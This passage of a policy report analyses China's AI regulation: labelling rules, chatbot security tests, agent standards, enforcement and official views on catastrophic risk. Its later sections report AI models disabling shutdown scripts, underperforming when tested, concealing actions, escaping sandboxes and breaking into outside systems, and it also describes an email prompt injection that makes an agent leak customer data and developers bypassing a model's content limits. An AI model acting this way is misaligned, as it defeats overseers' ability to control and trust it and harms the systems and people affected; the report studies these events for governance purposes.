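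| Content-labelling measures, September 2025 | AI services, online platforms, app stores and users | Attach and preserve visible and hidden labels | Set by other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, January 2026 | Anyone who runs a network | Protect the network and stop banned content, as before | Up to 10 million yuan |

"Influential" in the table stands for a vaguer Chinese phrase, "having public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". People originally associated the phrase with forums, livestreams and chat groups, where users can spread a message or organise a protest. Regulators now apply it to most chatbots open to the public. The wording concerns a system's effect on public opinion, not its capability, which is a good clue to what officials meant by *anquan* when they wrote these rules.

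The rules also cover more than politics. The algorithm provisions include typical use-based duties. They forbid shopping sites from using what they know about a customer to charge unreasonably different prices, and they require services to avoid algorithms that encourage addiction. Delivery companies must protect their couriers' rights when an algorithm assigns orders and calculates pay.

The labelling measures cover content from creation to publication. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The company must add a visible label to the picture, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438, requires the height of the lettering to be at least 5 percent of the picture's shorter side. The company must also put its name or code and a content number in the file's metadata, which viewers don't normally see. When the user posts the picture, the platform must check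 for this hidden label and tell viewers that AI generated the picture. If someone has removed the metadata but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must mark the picture as suspected AI content.

A user may ask the company for a copy without the visible label. The company can agree if it explains the user's duty to label the picture and keeps a record for at least six months. But the system depends on companies cooperating. Someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer can produce a picture with no label, which leaves the platform to detect it.

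The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into this national law for the first time, but they mostly instruct the state. A new article supports algorithm research, data and computing infrastructure, better ethical rules and closer monitoring of risk, but places no specific requirements on developers. The higher fines matter more to companies because the Interim Measures refer to this law for their penalties. A network operator that fails to stop banned content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious.

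That is similar to the maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Neither amount is large for a company like ByteDance, which can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on equipment. The power to suspend a service is a more serious threat, since customers can move to another chatbot in minutes.

### How a chatbot gets approved

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a chatbot that helps people write letters and plan holidays. The Interim Measures do not apply while only the company's own staff use the chatbot. Before opening it to the public, the company must assess its security and register the service through the provincial cyberspace office. The company must also enter the algorithm in a separate national register within ten working days of launch.

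China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the details of the assessment in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024. GB/T 45654, a national standard with the same general design, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but a company that ignored it would have trouble registering.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight, including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. The second has nine, which concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The third and fourth have twelve between them and cover commercial wrongs, such as the theft of trade secrets, and harm to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The fifth has two, which concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields that need high accuracy, such as medicine.

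The Hangzhou company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks in the first group and each of the nine discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the others. The company also needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It then samples from its training data and these banks.

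| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

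A request for slogans for a separatist movement would belong in the bank of questions the chatbot should refuse. A question about how the National People's Congress works would probably belong in the bank it should answer, which has to cover China's political system, history, culture and geography as well as ordinary facts about people's age, health and work. The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject, since one that refused 16 of 300 harmless questions would fail.

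The company may do all this itself or hire an outside assessor. It sends its report to the provincial office, along with material such as its test questions, list of blocked keywords and instructions for data labellers. Officials run their own tests and pass the application to the national regulator. If the application succeeds, the company gets a registration number, which it must display in the app. A smaller company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can usually follow a simpler process and register only with the provincial office.

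After approval, the company must still stop any banned content its chatbot produces, correct the model (by further training, for instance) and report the matter. It must also take complaints from the public, and inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

These tests are much better at finding common faults than rare, severe ones. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still reach the 90 percent mark. That may be tolerable for insults or bad medical summaries, although the allowance seems high even there. But a single answer with working instructions for a chemical weapon would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. The list of 31 risks also has no separate entry for skill at hacking, help with biological weapons or evasion of human control. Chinese guidance discusses these dangers, but it is voluntary.

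### Research, private use and frontier models

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exclusion covers a doctoral student's experiment, a steelworks that uses a model to summarise its maintenance records, a laboratory training the world's most capable model, and a company that serves only foreign customers.

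This is convenient for AI Plus because many of the factories and offices the programme wants to reach can adopt AI for their own staff without registering it. Internal use often poses less risk to the public, since a bad summary of a maintenance record may reach only the engineer who asked for it. But if a factory's AI controls a furnace, a mistake can still cause harm even without outside users, and the protection has to come from ordinary workplace-safety rules.

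The exclusion matters more for frontier models. While a developer is training a model, the Interim Measures do not require it to test whether the model can find software flaws, to protect the weights from theft or to stop training at some level of capability. They also do not cover how the developer's own researchers use the model. A Chinese company could train a model like OpenAI's Astra and use it internally for a year before these measures required an assessment.

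The measures are less clear about open-weight models. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. They do not mention companies that only upload the weights for others to download. Most Chinese developers of open-weight models also run a public chatbot, which they have to register. But the assessment concerns how that chatbot behaves, and people who download the weights can remove its safeguards.

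A laboratory is still subject to other laws while it trains a model. Data protection law applies if it uses personal information, and its engineers may not break into other companies' computers. Since November 2025, a rule not written specifically for AI has also required anyone who runs a network in China to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity, generally within four hours. California's AI law gives frontier developers 24 hours to report the most dangerous incidents and 15 days to report others.

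China's research ethics rules come closest to regulating AI work in the laboratory. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require institutions that do AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. For a short list of projects, outside experts must check the committee's decision. The list includes models that can sway or mobilise the public, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger safety or health. A frontier model could plausibly fall into either category. But the institution's own committee does the first review, and the measures set no technical threshold at which work must stop.

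If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the laboratory would probably have to answer to the police and the Cyberspace Administration. It is much less clear that any Chinese rule would have required it to contain the agents properly before the test. Trump is right to this extent, though American federal law has the same gap.

### AI companions

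The newest of the main rules took effect on 15 July 2026. It covers services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with the user, such as virtual girlfriends or confidants for lonely people.

The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft was unusually detailed about possible harms. It would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The draft would also have barred companies from imitating an elderly user's relatives. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have needed a security assessment.

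Chinese regulators often change drafts before issuing them, as when they softened the generative AI measures in 2023, so the final rules may differ from these details. The draft still shows how quickly regulators can respond to a particular use of AI, even one that capability-based rules would probably miss.

### Agents

An AI agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a customer-service agent that is supposed to look up orders but has enough access to issue refunds. In another example, a company's agent reads instructions that an attacker hid in an email and sends customer data to an outside address. The commentary notes that companies could already be liable for such failures under data protection, contract or tort law.

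In July 2026 Xinhua carried an article announcing that the world's first mandatory national standard for the security of AI agents had been approved as a project. The approval is an instruction to write the standard, which is not yet in force. China's Standardization Administration issued the official notice on 27 June and gave the drafters 18 months, until about the end of 2027 (国家标准委, 2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, leads the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national cyber-emergency centre, under the Cyberspace Administration.

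The agent standard comes first on a list of 29 planned mandatory standards, most of which cover goods such as heated cigarettes, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. Beijing plans to treat AI agents somewhat like other products that can injure their buyers, by setting minimum requirements that testers can check.

According to Xinhua, the standard will cover agents offered to the public. It would not apply to agents that a laboratory keeps private. Its drafters are concerned about information leaks, excessive permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from the user's intentions. They want requirements that regulators can use to decide which products may enter the market. Depending on how they write the tests, this could become the first binding Chinese standard to assess something close to loss of control.

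Millions of people could be using agents before the security standard becomes binding. The 70 percent adoption target, which covers agents, is for 2027, but the standard may not be finished until the end of that year. Companies also usually get time to prepare after a standard is published; the labelling standard took effect about six months later.

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies published a broader policy on agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls, while low-risk ones will regulate themselves. The document is a set of "opinions", not regulations as the headline says, and the Mondaq commentary calls it a policy document. Most new duties for hospitals or software companies will take effect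 only when regulators write them into rules or standards.

Officials have moved faster on identifying agents. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents at a conference in Beijing. The codes are part of a set of seven non-binding standards for how agents describe themselves, find one another and use tools. *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (etnet, 2026), a Hong Kong news item, reports that the market regulator intends to make the identity standards mandatory eventually. Identity codes can help investigators find out whose agent caused harm, such as emptying a bank account, but they do not prevent the harm.

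### Registrations and enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered generative AI services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so the assessment has not kept new services off the market. It is hard to judge how demanding the assessment is because the regulator names the services that pass but not those that fail or give up.

China's AI market extends well beyond the registered services. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026 and has 10,740 companies working on large models, agents, robots and related fields. Many of those companies do not need to register a chatbot of their own. In the same article, an official says the authorities have issued around 20 AI-related "regulations" since June 2025, but these cannot all be binding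 rules on companies, because his examples include ministries' guidelines for using AI in their own sectors.

Regulators do enforce the rules, mostly against small offenders and banned content. Two cases in Chongqing led to light penalties. In 2024 the cyberspace office of Nanchuan district found that an AI writing website had produced illegal content, so it warned the operator and suspended the writing tool for 15 days. Another district warned a company for offering access to ChatGPT without a security assessment or registration and ordered it to stop.

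Enforcement campaigns reach more companies. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of over 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included apps that undress people in photographs and tools for cloning voices without consent. These totals combine serious and minor offences, and they exclude violations that officials missed.

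Criminal penalties can be much harsher. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app called Alien Chat to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for making obscene material for profit. Their instructions to the underlying model had bypassed its limits on sexual content, and the court held them responsible for what the chatbot wrote in private conversations with adult users. Both appealed.

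In 2026 the government also blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, on grounds of industrial security and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to China Policy. Undoing an acquisition costs companies far more than a warning from a district office. The case concerned *anquan* in the sense of who should control a valuable technology, rather than whether the technology is safe to use.

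None of these cases concerned whether a model had a dangerous capability, such as finding new software flaws. The rules do not require tests for such capabilities, so regulators have little basis for punishing a company whose model fails one.

### Jobs

AI could also harm workers by doing what its buyers want. An agent that handles a bank's loan applications perfectly will pass a security test, but 200 clerks may lose their jobs. This risk comes almost entirely from deployment, so a government that promotes adoption has particular reason to plan for these job losses.

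The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for the government to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, help companies keep staff, retrain workers and assist people who lose their jobs. It also relies on AI to create jobs. AI Safety in China finds that employment is a distinct and prominent concern in the plan, whose only other concrete examples of dangers from AI are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

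These are instructions to officials and give workers no right to keep their jobs. Early in 2026 the government announced that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment. It is unclear whether the government has published it. Unless it takes the form of a ministerial rule, it too would bind officials more than employers.

Ordinary labour law offers some protection in the meantime. A Chinese employer may dismiss a worker if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company switched to AI and abolished his department. The company dismissed him, arguing that this was such a change. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI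 and could not make its employee bear the risk of that choice. Under the Labour Contract Law, unlawful dismissal normally entitles a worker to twice the usual severance pay.

An arbitration case does not bind courts elsewhere, but the authorities publish cases like this one to guide employers and other arbitrators. If courts across the country followed it, replacing staff with AI would become more expensive. Companies could still hire fewer graduates or leave posts empty when people retire. Dismissal law would not help young people who never got a job, and youth unemployment in China is already high.

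## How does Chinese policy treat catastrophic risk and loss of control?

Chinese officials have acknowledged since at least 2024 that AI could help terrorists make weapons or could escape human control. But they have done so mostly in speeches, plans and technical guidance, which do not directly bind companies. China's binding AI rules mainly concern content, personal data and services offered to the public.

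Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. AI could cause one by giving malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or by evading its developers and gathering resources and power for itself. A flood of AI-written political rumours would not normally count as a catastrophe, though it might worry Beijing just as much.

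### Xi's remarks and the Five-Year Plan

At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping talked mainly about applications and self-reliance. He also told officials to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response", so that AI would remain safe, reliable and controllable. He did not specify what kind of emergency he meant, which could include a leak of medical records, a power grid failure or a rogue AI.

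Ministries have to show that they are acting on a remark by Xi, even though it is not a law. The State Council soon published a white paper on national security that promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies such as AI. In March 2026, the 15th Five-Year Plan called for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. AI Safety in China describes this language as closely mirroring Xi's words.

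The plan applies these measures to AI's whole life cycle. Taken literally, that includes training, which the rules for public chatbots largely leave out. The previous five-year plan had only a brief reference to AI safety technology, so the subject has gained importance.

However, the only dangers the new plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. All three come mostly from ordinary use of AI and would rarely kill anyone. AI Safety in China considers the general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but the drafters could easily have added biological weapons or loss of control to their examples. The omission suggests that these risks were not among their main concerns, though it does not show that they dismissed them.

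Other officials were slightly more explicit at the same annual meetings in March 2026. The planning commission promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks. The industry minister said AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and advises the government as a delegate, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he also had a commercial reason to raise the subject.

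### Weapons, open models and loss of control in the TC260 framework

The most detailed official discussion of catastrophic risk comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also designed the chatbot tests. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists risks and suggests a remedy for each. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0, which TC260 and the national cyber-emergency centre published a year later. Neither version is binding.

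| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, obtain and use them | Terrorists and extremists could acquire the knowledge from models, including models that search through documents |
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans | The AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
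| Open-source models | Flaws in a model can pass to others built on it | Criminals could also use open models to train "malicious models" |

The weapons entry became more detailed in 2.0, but TC260 kept one of its main remedies, which is for developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training. This remedy is limited because much of the biology a weapon-maker needs is also in medical textbooks, and a developer that removed all of it would end up with a poor medical model. It also does little about the danger that TC260 added in 2.0, because a model that can search documents may find a recipe that was never in its training data.

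In the English text of version 2.0, "loss of control" has two meanings. The weapons entry warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", which means that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people. Elsewhere the phrase refers to AI that humans can no longer direct. Counts of the phrase in Chinese documents may therefore overstate the attention to rogue AI.

But TC260 gave rogue AI more attention in 2.0. In 1.0, rogue AI was the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes in people's attitudes to jobs, childbearing and education. In 2.0, TC260 made preventing it one of the principles for the whole framework and added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with the need for humans to keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the appendix recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" to stop a system at once. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity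 professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival, according to China Daily.

Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They find the proposed countermeasure unsatisfying. TC260 asks only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights.

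Sheehan and Singer think Chinese officials wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 publishes an English translation and presents it as part of China's global initiative on AI governance, which could mean it was written largely for foreign readers. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, it had also published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Alibaba, Huawei and several leading laboratories helped with 2.0, and they probably would not have given their engineers' time to a document meant only for diplomats.

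The new grading system in AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 could matter more than any single warning in it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the grading system among the most significant changes. Under it, officials in each sector should grade an AI system by how it is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. Intelligence is a property of the model, so this adds a little capability-based regulation to a mostly use-based approach. If health officials adopted these criteria, they might grade a highly autonomous scheduling agent higher than a simple booking program that does the same job.

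### After the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

On 14 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the release took place at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. A new version had come out every September, so the date doesn't indicate a hurried response. The framework's contents show the incidents' influence more clearly.

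TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, TC260 writes that some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user ordered them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and performed worse than they could, or concealed what they had done. Some also broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name any company in the box, but the last description fits OpenAI's agents.

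These examples show a weakness in the "one-click control" of version 2.0. An emergency switch works only if the AI cannot access it, and TC260 now reports cases in which models tampered with one. For a reliable switch, a hospital would have to put it outside the system its agent can change.

In the preface to 3.0, TC260 goes further, saying that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through "recursive self-improvement". It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the pace and direction of AI development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. A similar belief leads some Americans to expect a race to AGI, so China's emphasis on applications has not kept the idea out of official guidance. But the call for vigilance gives developers no criterion for when to stop training, and TC260 still calls innovation the "first priority" in the same paragraph where it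 asks for research into principles for catastrophic risk.

TC260 treats open and closed models fairly evenly in 3.0. It points out that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy at once, but also that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards and users cannot adjust them. Events in 2026 lend some support to each criticism. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July break-in because more restricted American models were less useful. It also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

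The longest addition in 3.0 is probably an appendix on managing agents. According to a commentary in OhmyNews, TC260 wants each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also wants a person to approve risky actions, and organisations that retire an agent to cancel its credentials and stop any running processes. These are sensible precautions against ordinary mistakes, but they would be less useful against a system capable of stealing another agent's credentials.

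Senior officials also spoke about the incidents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about warnings from American AI researchers, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). In July, Xi had told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an earlier version of the Reuters report. TC260 uses almost the same words in 3.0.

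The incidents did not prompt all of China's recent work on agents. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a danger in their agent policy of May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. They asked developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and wanted users to keep the final decision. The project to write a mandatory standard for agents began in June.

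Unlike some American developers that autumn, China has not suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has, or slowing the development of the most capable models. The Standard finds that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable through standards, assessments and state oversight. They have been willing to delay products. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules for generative AI, though the companies could keep training their models in the meantime.

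The outside testing this approach relies on is still incomplete. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, says China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write version 3.0 of the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations check the results and regulators do spot checks. This would be stricter than self-assessment alone if the outside testers know how to look for dangerous capabilities.

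### Planning for an AI emergency

China has a well-established system for handling emergencies such as floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and officials have started to add AI to it. In February 2025 the government issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists "artificial intelligence security" as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

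Zhang and colleagues infer from AI's place on the list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The inference is plausible but goes a little too far, because the list also includes network data security, where a typical incident is a leak of customers' records. AI's inclusion shows that officials expect AI incidents and want early warning of them, but not that they expect one to be as deadly as an earthquake.

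TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services, issued in September 2025, divides incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks as well as models that attackers have altered. Its procedure follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. A company that runs a chatbot should prepare a plan and assign staff in advance, then monitor user inputs and the chatbot's answers automatically and in real time to catch problems early. If an attacker tampers with the model, the company should limit the damage and then review its response.

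This guide is also voluntary, and it covers services. If a laboratory's unreleased model broke into another company's computers, there would be no user conversations to monitor. The laboratory would need different tools to watch what the model does during training and tests. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in March 2026 that several government departments jointly manage AI emergencies and hold regular drills. A drill for a rogue model would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the police, the internet regulator and the laboratory know whom to call, but his proposal has no legal force.

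### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up government institutes to study and test advanced AI. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which describes it more accurately and puts development first.

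The Association mainly brings Chinese experts together and represents them in discussions with foreign institutes. In July 2025 it convened the session at which Chinese developers updated their voluntary safety commitments. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company, demand access to a model or stop a release.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to stop a release either, and it depends on developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models. The main difference is that the British institute belongs to a government department and employs its own researchers to test models. In one of its own experiments, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got past a sandbox. The Association has to rely on its members' work, though some of them have real expertise. In November 2025, CAICT reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high-risk,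 partly because of how often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code.

Because the Association is a network, it can draw on several laboratories at once and did not have to recruit a new team. But if two members disagree about whether a model is dangerous, nobody in the Association has the authority to decide. Foreign officials who want to warn China about a dangerous model may also be unsure whether a message to the Association would reach anyone who could act on it.

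### A proposal to make thresholds mandatory

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, think China's emergency system has a gap in prevention. Existing rules mostly address content and ordinary security, while precautions against catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. The researchers compare what is missing to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes that reduce the losses.

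One proposal would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to maintain frontier safety policies, the advance commitments that American laboratories already use. These requirements would give developers specific duties in the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law. In the preparation phase, a developer would announce which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what result counts as crossing a threshold and what precautions would follow. In the monitoring phase, it would repeat the tests at set intervals.

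Suppose a Chinese developer plans an open-weight model. The developer's policy might require it to test how much the model helps with dangerous pathogens each time the computing power used in training doubles. If the model helped a biology student substantially more than a search engine does, the developer would have to secure the weights against theft and could not publish them until it had solved the problem.

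The proposal suits China partly because officials already know the four phases and would not need to build a new system. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have also published a framework with thresholds for biological threats, hacking and loss of control, which regulators could use as a model. Zhang and colleagues add that the numerical pass marks in the chatbot standard show that Chinese regulators are willing to set capability-based requirements. This argument is weaker, because the pass marks measure whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers rather than what it is capable of. Regulators can count how many of 300 forbidden questions a chatbot refuses much more easily than they can decide how much help with a pathogen to allow.

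As in California, each developer would still choose its own thresholds unless regulators set a minimum. A regulator without skilled testers would also have to rely on the developer's own reports. The proposal would therefore work better with the outside testing that Wang Zhiwei says China still lacks.

### The state security minister's warning

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine published his article on AI. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, calls the article one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses AI's dangers.

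Chen's greatest concern is that "hostile forces" could use fake images, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society, which he writes would threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives the fullest summary of his other concerns, which include foreign intelligence agencies using AI to gather secrets and careless Chinese users putting sensitive data into foreign chatbots. According to The Standard, he also warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

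| Danger | Chen's article, according to press reports | TC260's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Political rumours and "cognitive warfare" | The leading concern, with foreign enemies as the main culprits | One group of risks among many |
| Cyberattacks | Powerful foreign models threaten Chinese infrastructure | Any attacker can do more, and agents may attack without instructions |
| Export controls | They hold back innovation and disrupt supply | They are a supply-chain risk |
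| Weapons of mass destruction | Not among the risks China Daily lists | Terrorists might learn how to make them |
| AI that escapes human control | Not among the risks China Daily lists | Preventing it is a governing principle |

TC260's framework has more in common with Chen's article than a purely technical document would, because it has included cognitive warfare and foreign export controls since version 1.0. The two differ mainly about who or what causes the harm. In Chen's article the cause is usually a foreign government or another enemy using AI against China, while in TC260's framework it can also be the AI itself or a careless Chinese company.

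The difference between the two documents roughly reflects who wrote them, since an intelligence minister looks for enemies and engineers look for technical faults. Neither document is Beijing's single view of AI risk, but Chen has far more political power than a standards committee, which is a reason to think political security will get money and staff before loss of control does.

Some of his recommendations could still help with catastrophic risk. He wants a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on laws that cover research and development as well as applications. A law on research could apply to a laboratory before it offers a service. He also calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*), so he is not asking for AI development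 to stop.

### Binding duty, guidance or speech

The table sorts the main risks by the strongest measures that applied to each as of September 2026. The middle column includes plans that bind officials but not companies.

| Risk | Binding duty on companies | Guidance or plan | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Tests before launch; duty to stop it | TC260 framework | Chen |
| Deepfakes and breaches of privacy | Labels; data protection law | Five-Year Plan | Chen, on data leaks |
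| AI-assisted cyberattacks | General laws on hacking, network protection and incident reports, but no required test of a model's hacking skill | TC260 framework and emergency guide | Chen and Wang Lihong |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | No specific standard yet; a mandatory one is in preparation | Agent policy of May 2026; TC260 framework | Wang Lihong |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No specific test in the main AI rules | TC260 framework | Little in the speeches described here |
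| Misuse of downloaded open-weight models | Unclear if a company only publishes the weights | TC260 framework | Little in the speeches described here |
| An advanced AI that escapes human control | No specific duty in the main AI rules | TC260 framework | Xi and the foreign ministry |

Chinese guidance can become binding quickly. TC260 recommended clear labels for AI output in September 2024, and a mandatory labelling standard was in force a year later. A standard for loss of control would be harder to write than one for labels, whose size can be measured. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, and regulators would need to agree on one before they could write a test for it.

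## What do Chinese developers aim for, and what precautions do they take?

Most Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary, so safety depends heavily on the companies that build the models. Although national plans emphasise applying AI to economic growth, several leading developers say they want to build AGI, and some are only months behind their American rivals.

### Companies that want AGI

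Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and now calls itself Z.ai, is among the most explicit about pursuing AGI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a set of recommendations from Z.ai and Concordia AI, refers to Z.ai's "AGI mission" and describes the company as the first in China dedicated to developing large models for AGI. DeepSeek's founder and the head of Moonshot have also named AGI as their goal.

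Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025. The Jamestown Foundation quotes him as calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Around the same time, Alibaba planned to make its Qwen model an open "Android for the AI era", a reference to the operating system that Google lets phone makers use for free. A company can therefore pursue superintelligence and also diffusion, which means getting its current models into as many products as possible.

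These statements are hard to weigh because the companies have commercial reasons to make them. A start-up that promises AGI can probably attract investors and researchers more easily than one that promises better invoicing software, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that ever larger models need. Still, private investors do fund work toward AGI. In August 2025, the investment firm Shanda was reported to have hired Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua professor, to build an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek.

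### What the state pays for

State support encourages companies to work on applications, though probably only weakly. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI promoted research as well as uses in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Hangzhou's subsidy for industrial products might persuade a small start-up to build software for steelworks, but it would make little difference to a company as large as Alibaba.

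Computing vouchers are more neutral, since a company can use them to train a frontier model or to run a chatbot for a bank, unless the city attaches conditions.

Government purchasing could have a stronger effect, since a hospital or ministry buys tools that work now. A start-up that depends on such customers has to assign engineers to their problems instead of to its next model, though the revenue helps pay for that model. A company with few state customers and rich private backers has more freedom to ignore national priorities.

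### How far behind are they?

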